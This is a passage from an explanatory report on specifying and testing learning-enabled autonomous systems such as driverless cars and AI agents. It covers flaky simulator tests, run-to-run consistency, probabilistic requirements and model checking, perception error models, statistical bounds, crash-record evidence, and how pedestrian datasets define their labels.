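The last two rows use the same simulator and driving system. For lane keeping alone, 67% of the tests in town were flaky, compared with 1% of those on the empty road, so the rate depends heavily on what is in the scene. Some of BeamNG's variation may also come from random inputs, because the researchers could not fix the types of the other vehicles there, as they did in CARLA.

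Flakiness also depends on the design of the driving system. Pylot and Transfuser ran in the same simulator on similar tests, but 1% of Pylot's lane-keeping tests were flaky, compared with 40% of Transfuser's. Amini and colleagues suggest that a single network may pass small differences between images directly to the steering, whereas Pylot's conventional controller can smooth them out.

Discarding flaky tests as simulator errors can hide failures. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests in CARLA and found only one that was physically impossible, in which the streets disappeared. In 11 tests, vehicles behaved erratically, for example by spinning around. The other 28 showed normal driving with small differences, some of which decided whether there was a crash. The car came too close to another vehicle in 19 Pylot tests when the researchers ran each test once, and in 66 when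 they ran each one ten times, so discarding flaky tests would have hidden most of these failures.

### What it costs to remove the variation

Engineers can remove most irreproducibility from a computer, but each method has drawbacks. Fixing the seed makes random draws repeat without slowing the program, but the tests then cover only one of the possible sequences. Running a program on a single processor core fixes the order of its threads but loses the speed of parallel work. Thinking Machines removed the effect of batch size in a separate test with a smaller model. The standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, and the reproducible version took 42. To get reproducible results from CARLA, engineers have to leave a quarter of the computer's capacity unused, and they can't rely on any results after a collision.

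Changing the simulator may avoid non-determinism, at least in some scenarios. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* that 31.3% of a set of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA, but none were in MetaDrive. However, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes significant non-determinism in several common simulators.

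Engineers who keep a flaky simulator can repeat every test, but at 5.6 minutes per run, running 1,000 Pylot tests ten times each takes 39 days on one computer. Amini and colleagues trained a program to predict which tests are flaky and repeated only those, which cut 10,000 runs to 3,631. The worst cases this method found were more severe than those from single runs, though slightly less severe than those from running every test ten times. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running tests on several simulators, because a result they agree on is less likely to be flaky. However, simulators that share an unrealistic tyre model could agree on the wrong result.

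Removing randomness can also make a learned system worse. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested language models that repair software. At its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks in one setup. At temperature zero, it solved 20.4%, and the result still varied from 18.2% to 21.4% over ten runs. Another model, Devstral-2, did equally well at both settings.

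On a computer, then, irreproducibility is mostly a matter of engineering effort and is poor evidence of an unsolved specification problem. On a real street, the light, the traffic and the car's exact position are never the same twice, so engineers cannot repeat a test exactly. They can feed recorded sensor data back into the car's software, but if the software now steers differently, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the car's sensors would have recorded.

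### Why average success rates mislead

Most of the recent data on run-to-run consistency come from AI agents, in which a language model carries out a task on a computer over many steps. These agents fit the definition of a learning-enabled autonomous system, and researchers can give them the same task repeatedly at little risk.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, and the runs are independent. If it has a 90% chance of success on every task, the chance that it passes a given task five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. But if it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, it passes 90% of tasks five times in a row. In general, if p is the agent's success rate on a single task, the expected share of tasks it passes k times in a row is the average of pᵏ over all tasks. For an average success rate a, this share can be anywhere from aᵏ to a.

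Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task therefore scores 0.64, but it would score 1 if it always failed the same tenth of the tasks and always succeeded on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Consistency remained low throughout, even though the newer models solved many more tasks.

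An agent can be consistent because it fails every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, one agent got none of 18 tasks of a certain type completely right in three attempts.

Real agents fall between the two extremes. In its best setup, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average. If all tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved only 0.5% of them five times in a row. If it had been fully consistent, it would have solved 34.4% five times in a row. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts and 52.9% in at least one.

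Newer models also vary from run to run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia et al., 2026) examined five current models on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 command-line tasks. The models passed 180 times in their first runs, but in 68 of these cases the model failed the same task at least once in five runs. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run and failed 21 of them at least once. On a benchmark of professional tasks, between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the model, moved between pass, partial and fail over five runs. The average scores hardly changed, because lucky passes and unlucky failures cancelled out.

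Five runs are not enough to classify a task reliably. A task with a 95% success rate passes all five runs 77% of the time, and would then look stable. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, they found that 25% of 87 tasks were unstable in one series and 46% of 50 tasks drawn from the same 87 were unstable in another.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) investigated why agents that operate a computer through its screen vary in this way. An agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers first removed the random choice of words and the effect of batch size from three smaller models. The share of tasks passed three times in a row rose to 18% and 20.5% for two models, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three still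 passed some tasks on one run and failed them on another.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit, using the programs that grade the tasks.

| Model | Average success, before and after | Three successes in a row, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6%, 68.1% | 45.4%, 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2%, 73.1% | 61.2%, 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8%, 55.5% | 35.7%, 38.2% |

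For GPT-5 and Claude, the share of tasks with three successes in a row rose by more than the average success rate, so the clearer instructions made them more consistent as well as more successful. Kimi became more successful but no more consistent. If an instruction has several reasonable meanings and the agent may choose a different one on each run, the ambiguity makes its behaviour vary between runs. A more precise specification can therefore reduce variation that looks like a fault in the model. However, these instructions drew on grading criteria that an ordinary user would have to work out and write down.

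These figures can't be applied to driverless cars, which do different work with different software. But Rabanser and colleagues point out that a system that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone, and this holds for driverless cars too.

### When variation is harmless

When a safety condition applies to single traces and every allowed trace meets it, a system that produces only allowed traces is safe, however it chooses among them. For example, if all four parking spaces are safe, it doesn't matter whether the car chooses by a rule, a random number or a rounding error.

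A contract for a learned component may allow a range of outputs, or attach probabilities to them, instead of requiring a single output. Zheng and colleagues propose an architecture that relies on this idea, in which a learned controller drives while a runtime monitor checks it. If the learned controller is about to do something unsafe, a simpler controller with verified behaviour takes over. Variation within the safe range then needs no further explanation.

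The reply fails if engineers have checked each step but not the whole run. Suppose there is a post in the middle of the road, and the specification allows the car to steer left or right at each step. Passing the post on either side is safe. But a car that alternates between left and right, like the system above, also complies with the specification, and it drives into the post. To prevent this, the specification must require the car to pass on one side or the other.

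Two systems can also create a danger by combining choices that would each be safe alone. When two delivery robots meet in a corridor, each may move to its own left or its own right. If one moves left and the other right, they end up on the same side and collide. Requiring every robot to move left would prevent this, even though left is no safer than right in itself.

The engineers are also often wrong about what is safe. Suppose a car parked in one of the four spaces would block a fire exit, and nobody noticed this when writing the specification. A car that always takes the nearest space might never use that one, but a car that chooses at random eventually will. Testers may not see this happen, because a single test has a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears in one run in ten. One successful run after a repair is equally weak evidence that the repair worked.

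Finally, some requirements compare one decision with another, so checking each decision separately is not enough. In Seshia's example of a network that rates loan applications, each rating may be acceptable on its own, but two almost identical applicants should not get very different ratings. Consistency can also be unfair, as when a hospital robot may deliver medicines to either of two wards first but always chooses the same one. The other ward always waits, so tossing a coin would be fairer.

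## Requirements stated as probabilities

Engineers cannot guarantee that a learned detector will never miss a pedestrian, so they promise that it will rarely do so. A requirement on a whole vehicle can also be stated as a probability, for example "the chance of leaving the lane within ten minutes is below one in a million". No single run can violate such a requirement, because a car that leaves its lane after three minutes may still have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. To check the requirement, engineers have to calculate the probability from a model or estimate it from a large amount of driving.

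### From a sentence to a calculation

Probabilistic temporal logic adds an operator, P, to ordinary temporal logic. If a model of the car moves in steps of one second, ten minutes are 600 steps, and the requirement becomes:

P<0.000001 [ ◇≤600 out of lane ]

*The probability that the car is out of its lane at some point in the next 600 steps is less than one in a million.*

P stands for the total probability of the traces that satisfy the formula inside the brackets, which the checker compares with the bound.

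The probabilities come from a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state in one step. These chances depend only on the current state and not on how the system got there. A very small chain for lane keeping might look like this:

| State now | Next: centre | Next: edge | Next: out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
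| Edge | 99.9999% | 0 | 0.0001% |
| Out of lane | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A probabilistic model checker, such as the program PRISM, works backwards. Let xₖ(s) be the chance of being out of the lane within k steps, starting from state s. With no steps left, it is 1 if the car is already out and 0 otherwise. For each further step, the checker averages the previous values, weighted by the table:

xₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × xₖ₋₁(s′)

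The sum runs over all next states s′. After one round, the chance is one in a million from the edge and still 0 from the centre. After 600 rounds, it is about 0.6 in a million from the centre, because the car drifts to the edge about 0.6 times in ten minutes and one such drift in a million takes it out. From the edge, it is about 1.6 in a million.

The English requirement doesn't specify when the ten minutes begin. This car meets it if they begin when the car is in the centre of the lane, but fails if they may begin at any moment, including just after the car has drifted to the edge.

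### Probabilities in NASA's requirements tool

Engineers using NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) have to settle such questions as they write. They type a sentence in restricted English, and the tool translates it into temporal logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extended FRET to express probabilities, which it previously could not do. A sentence now has up to seven fields in a fixed order, and only the component, "shall" and the response are required.

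| Field | Lane-keeping example |
|---|---|
| Scope (mode of operation) | in motorway mode |
| Condition | whenever moving |
| Component | Car |
| Shall | shall |
| Probability | with probability > 0.999999 |
| Timing | for 10 minutes |
| Response | satisfy in_lane |

The condition field determines which ten-minute periods the requirement covers. "Whenever moving" starts a new period at every moment the car is moving, while "upon moving" starts one only when the car sets off. Without a scope or a condition, the requirement covers only the first ten minutes of the run.

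FRET builds the formula from the inside out. If we leave out the scope, the example becomes:

P≥1 [ □ ( moving → P>0.999999 [ □≤600 in lane ] ) ]

The tool first translates the timing and the response, then encloses them in P with the stated bound. It then adds the condition and finally an outer P≥1, which requires the rest to hold with probability 1. The result is in PCTL*, a logic that allows any temporal formula inside the brackets of P. A scope makes the formula much longer because the formula has to define when the mode begins and ends.

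The meaning of a requirement depends on where the probability is placed. Suppose a vehicle strays onto the runway in one landing in 1,000, and the detector never reports it. The statement "with probability at least 0.99, if there is an incursion, the detector reports it" is still true, because 99.9% of landings have no incursion. The statement "if there is an incursion, then with probability at least 0.99 the detector reports it" is false, as it should be. Mavridou and colleagues therefore put the probability just before the timing, so that it applies only to the response.

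To check the translations, they randomly generated more than 7,000 small Markov chains, worked out the correct verdict for each with a separate program and compared it with PRISM's. The comparison showed that an early version of the formula imposed no requirement if a mode of operation never ended, a mistake they might easily have missed by eye.

They then tried to express 391 requirements from research papers, a public benchmark and the aerospace company RTX, and succeeded with 334, or 85%. Most failures involved timing, such as requirements that an event happen "between 0.5 and 2 time units" from now. The true coverage is somewhat lower, because they had excluded requirements that PCTL* cannot express.

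All 21 of RTX's requirements were among the successes. They concern an aircraft that taxis, takes off and lands by itself, using both learned and conventional sensors. The English version of one requires detection of an incursion "with probability greater than 0.99%", which a detector could achieve while missing 99 incursions in 100. The FRET version gives the probability as 0.9999. The tool would translate either figure correctly, so someone who knows the system has to notice the error. Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours going through the requirements' meanings with RTX.

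This is good evidence that engineers can write probabilistic requirements precisely. It does not show how to choose a figure such as 0.9999, or whether any detector achieves it.

### Replacing the network with a table of its errors

RTX checked its requirements against a probabilistic model of its system. Researchers can't calculate from first principles how often the perception network in such a system will misread a scene, so they measure how often it makes errors and use those frequencies in the Markov chain in place of the network. They call this a probabilistic abstraction of perception.

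The measurements form a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gave each estimate for each actual state. On the three-position taxiway, suppose that when the aircraft is on the left, the network outputs "left" for 96% of images, "centre" for 3% and "right" for 1%. Since the controller steers by these estimates, the aircraft has a 96% chance of moving to the centre, a 3% chance of staying on the left and a 1% chance of leaving the taxiway. The other two positions supply the remaining rows of the chain's transition matrix, and the checker needs no other information about the network. This turns a component's accuracy into a figure for the whole system. Zheng and colleagues warn that a strong benchmark score for a component does not establish how the whole system will perform.

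A network may make different errors by day and by night. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues measured a separate confusion matrix for each condition. Their main example, the taxiway network TaxiNet, estimated the aircraft's heading correctly for 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft was near the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network got 964 bright images right and judged the aircraft to be turned to one side in 44. For dark images, the figures were 499 and 621.

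A scenario is a condition together with a duration, such as 20 steps in the dark. For each scenario and starting state, the method computes the probability of an error and the probability of finishing in each state without one. In a sequence of two scenarios, the aircraft fails if it makes an error in the first, or if it completes the first without error and then makes one in the second, starting from the state it reached. If the matrix A holds the finishing probabilities and the vector b the error probabilities, the error probabilities of the sequence are b₁ + A₁b₂.

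The table gives the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line, if it has at least a 90% chance of starting near the centre and pointing straight ahead.

| Two scenarios of 20 steps | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

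The single matrix gives a figure ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for the dark.

Often nobody knows the order of conditions in advance. Suppose that each scenario has an error probability of at most ε from any permitted start, and that aircraft that complete it without error are again in a permitted position. Then k scenarios in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For TaxiNet in an unpredictable mixture of light and dark, Watson and colleagues obtained ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% after five scenarios, too high to be of much use. The same calculation for a simulated racing car gave a bound of zero on straight track of any length. For four bends in a row, the error probability was 34% turning left and 7% turning right, so a designer would know to work on left turns first. Watson and colleagues advise against taking the absolute figures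 too seriously, because their models simplify the real systems.

### Misses that come together

The calculation is exact, so any doubt about the result concerns what went into it. It has three premises.

- The images used for the matrix are representative of those the system will meet in that condition. They need the right mixture of scenes, for the same reason that a test set of cats and dogs does.
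- Somebody has listed all the conditions. A system with matrices for light and dark has none for a low sun that shines straight into the lens.
- The network's errors depend only on the condition and the modelled state. If the aircraft is on the left in the dark, its chance of a wrong estimate is the same whether or not the previous estimate was wrong.

Watson and colleagues state the third premise explicitly as a simplifying assumption. It can make an enormous difference. For example, a detector might miss pedestrians in 1% of frames, in a car that fails to brake in time if the detector misses the same person in five frames in a row.

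| How the misses are related | Chance of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| Every frame is independent | 1 in 10 billion |
| After a miss, the next frame is a miss half the time | 1 in 1,600 |
| After a miss, the next frame is a miss nine times in ten | About 1 in 150 |
| The detector misses the same encounters throughout | 1 in 100 |

In every row, the detector misses 1% of frames. That rate guarantees only that the resulting probability is at most 1%, so a specification that gives only a per-frame rate leaves the car's level of safety uncertain by a factor of 100 million or more.

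Which row is closest to the truth depends on why the detector fails. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception in automated driving, contrasts two causes of error in locating an oncoming car. Errors due to rain or snow can be treated as independent, because each frame catches different drops, but if the car's surface reflects badly, the problem recurs in every frame. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues more generally that detection depends mainly on hidden features of the object and its surroundings that last from frame to frame, such as a pedestrian's dark coat against a dark hedge.

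*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations in which the length of gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A car with a poor detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

The premise is therefore false in some important cases. Engineers can avoid relying on it in two ways. The first is to add the hidden feature to the state, so that "hard to see" and "easy to see" become separate states with separate error rates. The 2019 paper on tracking does this with one yes-or-no variable. This method works if the feature is real and lasts as long as the model predicts, but someone has to estimate how common the feature is.

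The alternative is to set the target for whole sequences and measure those, as SMIRK's developers did with sequences of five images. Their target allows five misses in a row in up to 1% of sequences, whatever the cause. This is a weak requirement, but it doesn't assume that misses are independent. A stricter target would need many more recorded encounters, because 10,000 frames from 100 encounters are closer to 100 pieces of evidence than to 10,000.

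### Intervals instead of single figures

A confusion matrix from a limited number of images is also only an estimate. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), an earlier study of TaxiNet, notes that such estimates can differ from the true probabilities by any amount, and computes a range for the final result. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, include a range in the model itself. Their car brakes when its detector reports a stationary obstacle and the car is close enough to need to brake.

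1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bands, for example of 5 metres each.
2. For each band, they compute a confidence interval for the detection probability. If there are 42 bands and they want to be 95% confident that every interval is right, each one needs a confidence of about 99.9%, because the chances of a mistake add up.
3. They widen each interval by the amount that a curve fitted to the data rises or falls within the band, since the detector may do better at its near end than at its far end.

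The result is a Markov model with intervals instead of single probabilities. The checker computes the highest and lowest crash probabilities that the intervals allow. The true crash probability lies between these bounds with the chosen confidence, provided the curve captures how much detection varies within a band.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator with the object detector YOLO11 and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They built the models from 181,000 images, taken on 500 approaches at a steady 6 metres per second. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times from 20 metres per second, and the car crashed in 330 of those runs. The range from their method contained the true safety probability for every width of band they tried, while the result from a model with single values never did.

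This is good evidence against using single figures, but the confidence attached to the intervals is less well supported. The formula in the second step treats every image as an independent trial, but at 6 metres per second each approach contributed eight or nine images to every 5-metre band, all of the same car from almost the same place. If the detector's errors persist from one image to the next, the intervals are too narrow. The third step widens them, which may be why the method succeeded anyway.

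Wide intervals can also make a good system look bad. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to a simulated vehicle that heads for a waypoint. Dividing the area into squares 1 unit wide gave a guaranteed probability of success of 3.6%, and halving the width of the squares raised it to 99.98%. A low guarantee may therefore result from a coarse model, so engineers should refine the model before they redesign the vehicle.

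The intervals describe the detector in the surroundings the data came from, so under distribution shift they guarantee nothing by themselves. Peper and colleagues therefore collect new data in the new surroundings, calculate which error rates are plausible there, and then calculate the probability that these lie inside the old intervals. The resulting guarantee combines a confidence that the model still applies with a minimum probability that the system is safe if it does.

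The researchers tried this on the waypoint task in 14 simulated environments. In the four that matched the original, the vehicle always succeeded and the check gave a confidence between 65% and 78%. In the ten with a strong shift, the vehicle succeeded in at most about half its runs and the confidence was 0 every time. The check separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because the researchers left out small shifts that they could not classify.

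The figures are also medians over all positions of the vehicle, so the detector might behave quite differently in nearly half of them without lowering the result. The theorem behind the guarantee covers a stricter version based on the worst position, which Peper and colleagues rejected in practice because positions with few data made it far too pessimistic. Either version needs fresh data with known true positions, so it can help a company that is about to open in a new city, but not a car that drives into unexpected fog.

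### Bounds on the size of an error

Conformal prediction estimates a bound on the size of a network's error. Suppose engineers have measured the error on 99 examples. They sort the errors and take the 95th smallest as their bound. If the next example comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the bound. The engineers don't need to know how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

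If the examples are single images, the method gives little assurance about a whole run, because misses tend to cluster. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead treats each run as one example. It divides the system's states into regions and records the largest error in each region during each run. The bound for a region then covers every image in that region during a new run, however closely the errors are related. As with the intervals above, the confidence for each region must be higher than the confidence for all of them together. For 95% confidence over ten regions, each needs 99.5%, which takes at least 199 runs.

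Separate bounds help because a network may be accurate in one region and poor in another. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses them in reachability analysis, which calculates every state the system could reach if the errors stay within their bounds. The calculation branches whenever the system might be in either of two regions, so the method merges branches to keep the computation manageable, which loses some precision. In two case studies, it gave tighter results than earlier methods. Zheng and colleagues suggest writing such bounds into the specification of the interface between a network and the software that uses its output. An engineer could then design a controller for "position correct to within half a metre in 99% of runs" without examining the network.

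Conformal prediction requires the new run to come from the same source as the recorded ones. If the lens gets dirty or the car moves to a new city, the 95% no longer applies, and the method gives no warning. A new controller can have the same effect, because it takes the vehicle through different states and the network receives different images. Rare failures also require a lot of data. To bound the error in all but one run in a million, engineers would need 999,999 recorded runs.

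### What follows from zero failures

The number of runs is a problem for every method that relies on data, and a short calculation shows its scale. Suppose a system has run n times without a failure, and each run independently fails with probability p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. If p were so high that this chance was below 5%, the clean record would be surprising. The largest value of p that we can't rule out in this way satisfies:

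e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For the lane-keeping requirement, n would have to be three million, where each trial is a ten-minute drive and the car never leaves its lane in any of them. That is 500,000 hours of driving, or 57 years for one car. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving around the clock could do it in three weeks, so a large company could test a "one in a million" requirement, but a research group could not.

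Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). If some type of crash had never happened in that distance, its rate would probably be below 3 per 270 million miles, or one per 90 million. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year. If these cars did all of that driving, a rate just under that limit would still mean about 33,000 such crashes a year.

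The limit is much weaker for particular conditions. If 1% of the miles were in heavy rain at night, then 2.7 million miles without a certain type of crash would show only that its rate in those conditions is below one per 900,000 miles. The calculation also assumes that the miles are independent, which is not fully true of cars that share the same software. A fault triggered by a particular date could be absent from all 270 million miles and then affect every car on that date.

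### Whether a good crash record is enough

Over the same 270 million miles, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. One could conclude that specifications are unnecessary. Nobody writes a list of environment assumptions for human drivers before letting them drive, and a crash record measures what people care about. Unlike a confusion matrix, it reflects the effects of wet leaves, electric scooters, runs of missed frames and everything else that a model might leave out, each in proportion to how often it occurs on those roads.

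This argument is persuasive for injury crashes in the places where Waymo already drives. Such crashes are common enough for 270 million miles to give a clear result, and that record is much stronger evidence than anything engineers could currently deduce from listed assumptions. It also shows that a company can make cars safer than human drivers without first working out how to describe a city street.

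The argument is weaker for rare events, because common kinds of crash make up most of the overall injury-crash rate. The cars could be far better than people at avoiding everyday collisions but worse in a situation that arises once in 100 million miles, and the worse performance would hardly change the overall rate.

It is also weaker for new places. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car has 17% as many injury crashes per mile as a human driver on dry roads and 150% as many on ice, and that human drivers have the same crash rate on both. If 1% of the car's miles are icy, it will have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. In a town where half the miles are icy, it would have about a sixth fewer. The average must be reported with a description of where the miles were driven, which is an operational design domain with probabilities attached.

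Waymo's 270 million miles also come from a succession of software versions, and the record of the older versions is evidence about the latest one only to the extent that the latest behaves like them. A company that relied on crash records alone would have to release each version to find out whether it was safe.

The average can also hide problems like those behind Waymo's recalls over flooded lanes and closed construction zones. The closed-lane incidents happened during the period the comparison covers, but they caused no reported injuries, so a count of injury crashes would leave them out. Engineers and regulators still treated both problems as defects. To do so, they needed a view about what a car should do at a flooded lane or a row of cones, which a crash rate doesn't provide.

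"Fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers" is a requirement stated as a probability. Someone had to choose to count injuries rather than deaths or near misses, to measure by miles rather than hours, and which drivers to compare with. Applying the crash record to future driving also requires the environment assumption that future driving conditions will resemble past ones. That is reasonable for next month in Phoenix, but much less so for a first winter in a city with snow.

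## Tasks defined only by examples or rewards

Measuring whether a detector finds 93% of pedestrians requires deciding who counts as a pedestrian. People who make data sets for driving research have to decide this because they need to instruct the annotators who mark every person in thousands of images. These instructions are a good place to look for a definition of the task.

### Who counts as a pedestrian

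Most definitions of "pedestrian" make it hard to classify a reflection in a shop window, a life-size figure on a poster, a person in a bear costume, or a cyclist who has got off to walk.

*Mixed Signals* (2025), a traffic data set, defines pedestrians as "individuals traveling on foot". This definition includes the walking cyclist and the person in the costume, and excludes the poster. Taken literally, it also excludes someone standing at the kerb who may be about to cross.

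*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran et al., 2016) avoids that problem. Its class "person" contains all humans who "would primarily rely on their legs to move if necessary", whether they are walking, standing or sitting. It explicitly includes people who push a bicycle or stand next to one with both legs on the same side, so it would have included the woman in Tempe. A cyclist waiting at a red light with one leg on each side presumably belongs to a separate class, "rider".

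Data sets label other road users differently. Cordts and colleagues class someone on a skateboard as a rider, but Scale AI, a company that labels data for customers, categorises them as a pedestrian. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street data sets, the LLVIP data set counts everybody as a pedestrian, including cyclists and passengers. A detector that perfectly follows one definition would therefore make mistakes when judged by another.

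The person in the bear costume is human and so counts under all these definitions, but the image shows only a bear. An annotator who can't tell whether anyone is inside has to guess.

In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) leave open whether a detector should report posters and reflections as pedestrians. They asked annotators to search each image for fake humans, including statues and mannequins, and mark them as "ignore regions". The researchers do not use these regions as background examples in training or count detections there as mistakes in testing. A detector that reports every poster as a pedestrian can therefore get the same score as one that reports none. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a car that brakes hard for an advertisement may be hit from behind.

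*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) gives posters and reflections separate tags, so each user of the data can decide how to treat them. The right decision may depend on the car's design. Although a reflection is not a pedestrian, it may reveal a child behind a parked van.

### Labelled data as the specification

A training program receives only the images and their labels, not the instructions the annotators followed, which is why the National Academies regard the data as the specification of a learned component. Since nobody can collect every possible image, the right answer for nearly all images doesn't follow from the data without a further assumption.

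The committee's premise is that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels, which is a form of smoothness. If one example shows a pedestrian 20 metres away and another the same pedestrian at 30 metres, a network that estimates distance should answer "25 metres" for an image halfway between them. The committee uses "between" informally and notes that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty satisfying this premise.

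The premise is plausible only if "between" refers to scenes rather than pixels. Averaging the pixels of the two images gives two faint pedestrians of different sizes, rather than one at 25 metres. But to compare scenes, somebody has to name the variables that distinguish them, which brings back the problem of missing variables in descriptions of the environment.

Even with the right variables, the premise leaves two gaps. It does not cover inputs that fall outside the range of the examples, such as a person lying in the road when the examples only show people on their feet. It also does not determine where the label should change from "person" to "not a person", because there is no label halfway between them.

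A network's output can also vary smoothly with the wrong variable. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. It might have responded consistently to every amount of snow and still mistaken a husky in the snow for a bear.

The committee advises designers to write a specification for the training data. For each driving scenario, they should state how much data they need and along which "dimensions of variability" it must vary, such as the height, width, colour and speed of other vehicles. Reviewers can read this specification and object to what it leaves out, which they can't do with a million images. It helps only with dimensions that designers or reviewers have thought of.

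The specification is more accurately described as the labelling instructions and the purpose behind them, and the labelled images as a sample of what follows from it. If the labels themselves were the specification, none of them could be wrong. Yet the 2025 survey found reflections on car bodywork and figures on posters labelled as distant groups of people, and it treats those labels as errors, which requires a standard outside the data. People who dispute a label can therefore appeal to the instructions. But the gaps remain, because the training program still receives only the sample.

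### Conditions that need no definition of a pedestrian

Researchers have also proposed partial specifications, which are conditions that any acceptable detector should meet, however we define a pedestrian. A well-studied one, robustness, is a strict version of the condition that similar inputs get similar actions. It requires the detector to give the same answer for a test image and every altered copy within a fixed distance of it, measured by changes to individual pixels. This rules out networks whose answer an attacker can change with alterations too small for people to notice.

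However, the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor guide to what people notice. Suppose each of the 360,960 pixels in an image for SMIRK's detector has a brightness between 0 and 1. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness. Raising every pixel by 0.01, which hardly anyone would see, gives a distance of 6. Turning a patch of 6 by 6 pixels from black to white also gives a distance of 6, and that patch could be a distant pedestrian's head. A limit of 6 would require the network to ignore a change that may matter, but would not cover a uniform change of 0.02.

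This condition is precise, so the remaining difficulty is mostly in verifying it. In 2025 the National Academies reported that methods for proving that it holds cover only highly restrictive classes of change and do not scale to large networks.

A metamorphic relation specifies how the answer should change when testers alter the input in a known way. If they mirror an image, the detected pedestrians should move to the mirrored positions. If they add light rain, the detected positions should stay the same. Testers don't need to know the right answer for the original image, so they can run such tests on unlabelled images. They must still decide how much rain to add, because enough rain would hide the pedestrians from anyone.

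Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) answer that question by experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Their principle is that a change to an image should not affect the machine's performance if it doesn't affect people's. They turn this into a testable requirement in four steps.

1. They measured how much an alteration such as frost, blur or noise degrades an image, on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1. The score is 1 minus a standard measure of how much visual information survives.
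2. They showed original and altered images to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car in the picture.
3. For each of eight kinds of alteration, they found the score at which people's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. For frost it was 0.84.
4. They required a network to be at least as accurate on images altered up to that score as on the originals.

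A second version requires the network's answers to stay the same, whether or not they are right, and needs no correct labels.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The test was stricter for networks than for people. A drop in a person's accuracy counted only if it was significant, while a network passed only if it was shown to have no drop. Even a network that lost no accuracy would pass only about one time in 20. With added noise, ResNet-50 lost 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61, so it failed, though it would have passed by the criterion for people.

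Some of the other gaps are too large to explain this way. One network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when contrast changed by amounts that people tolerated. All 13 networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how current networks would perform.

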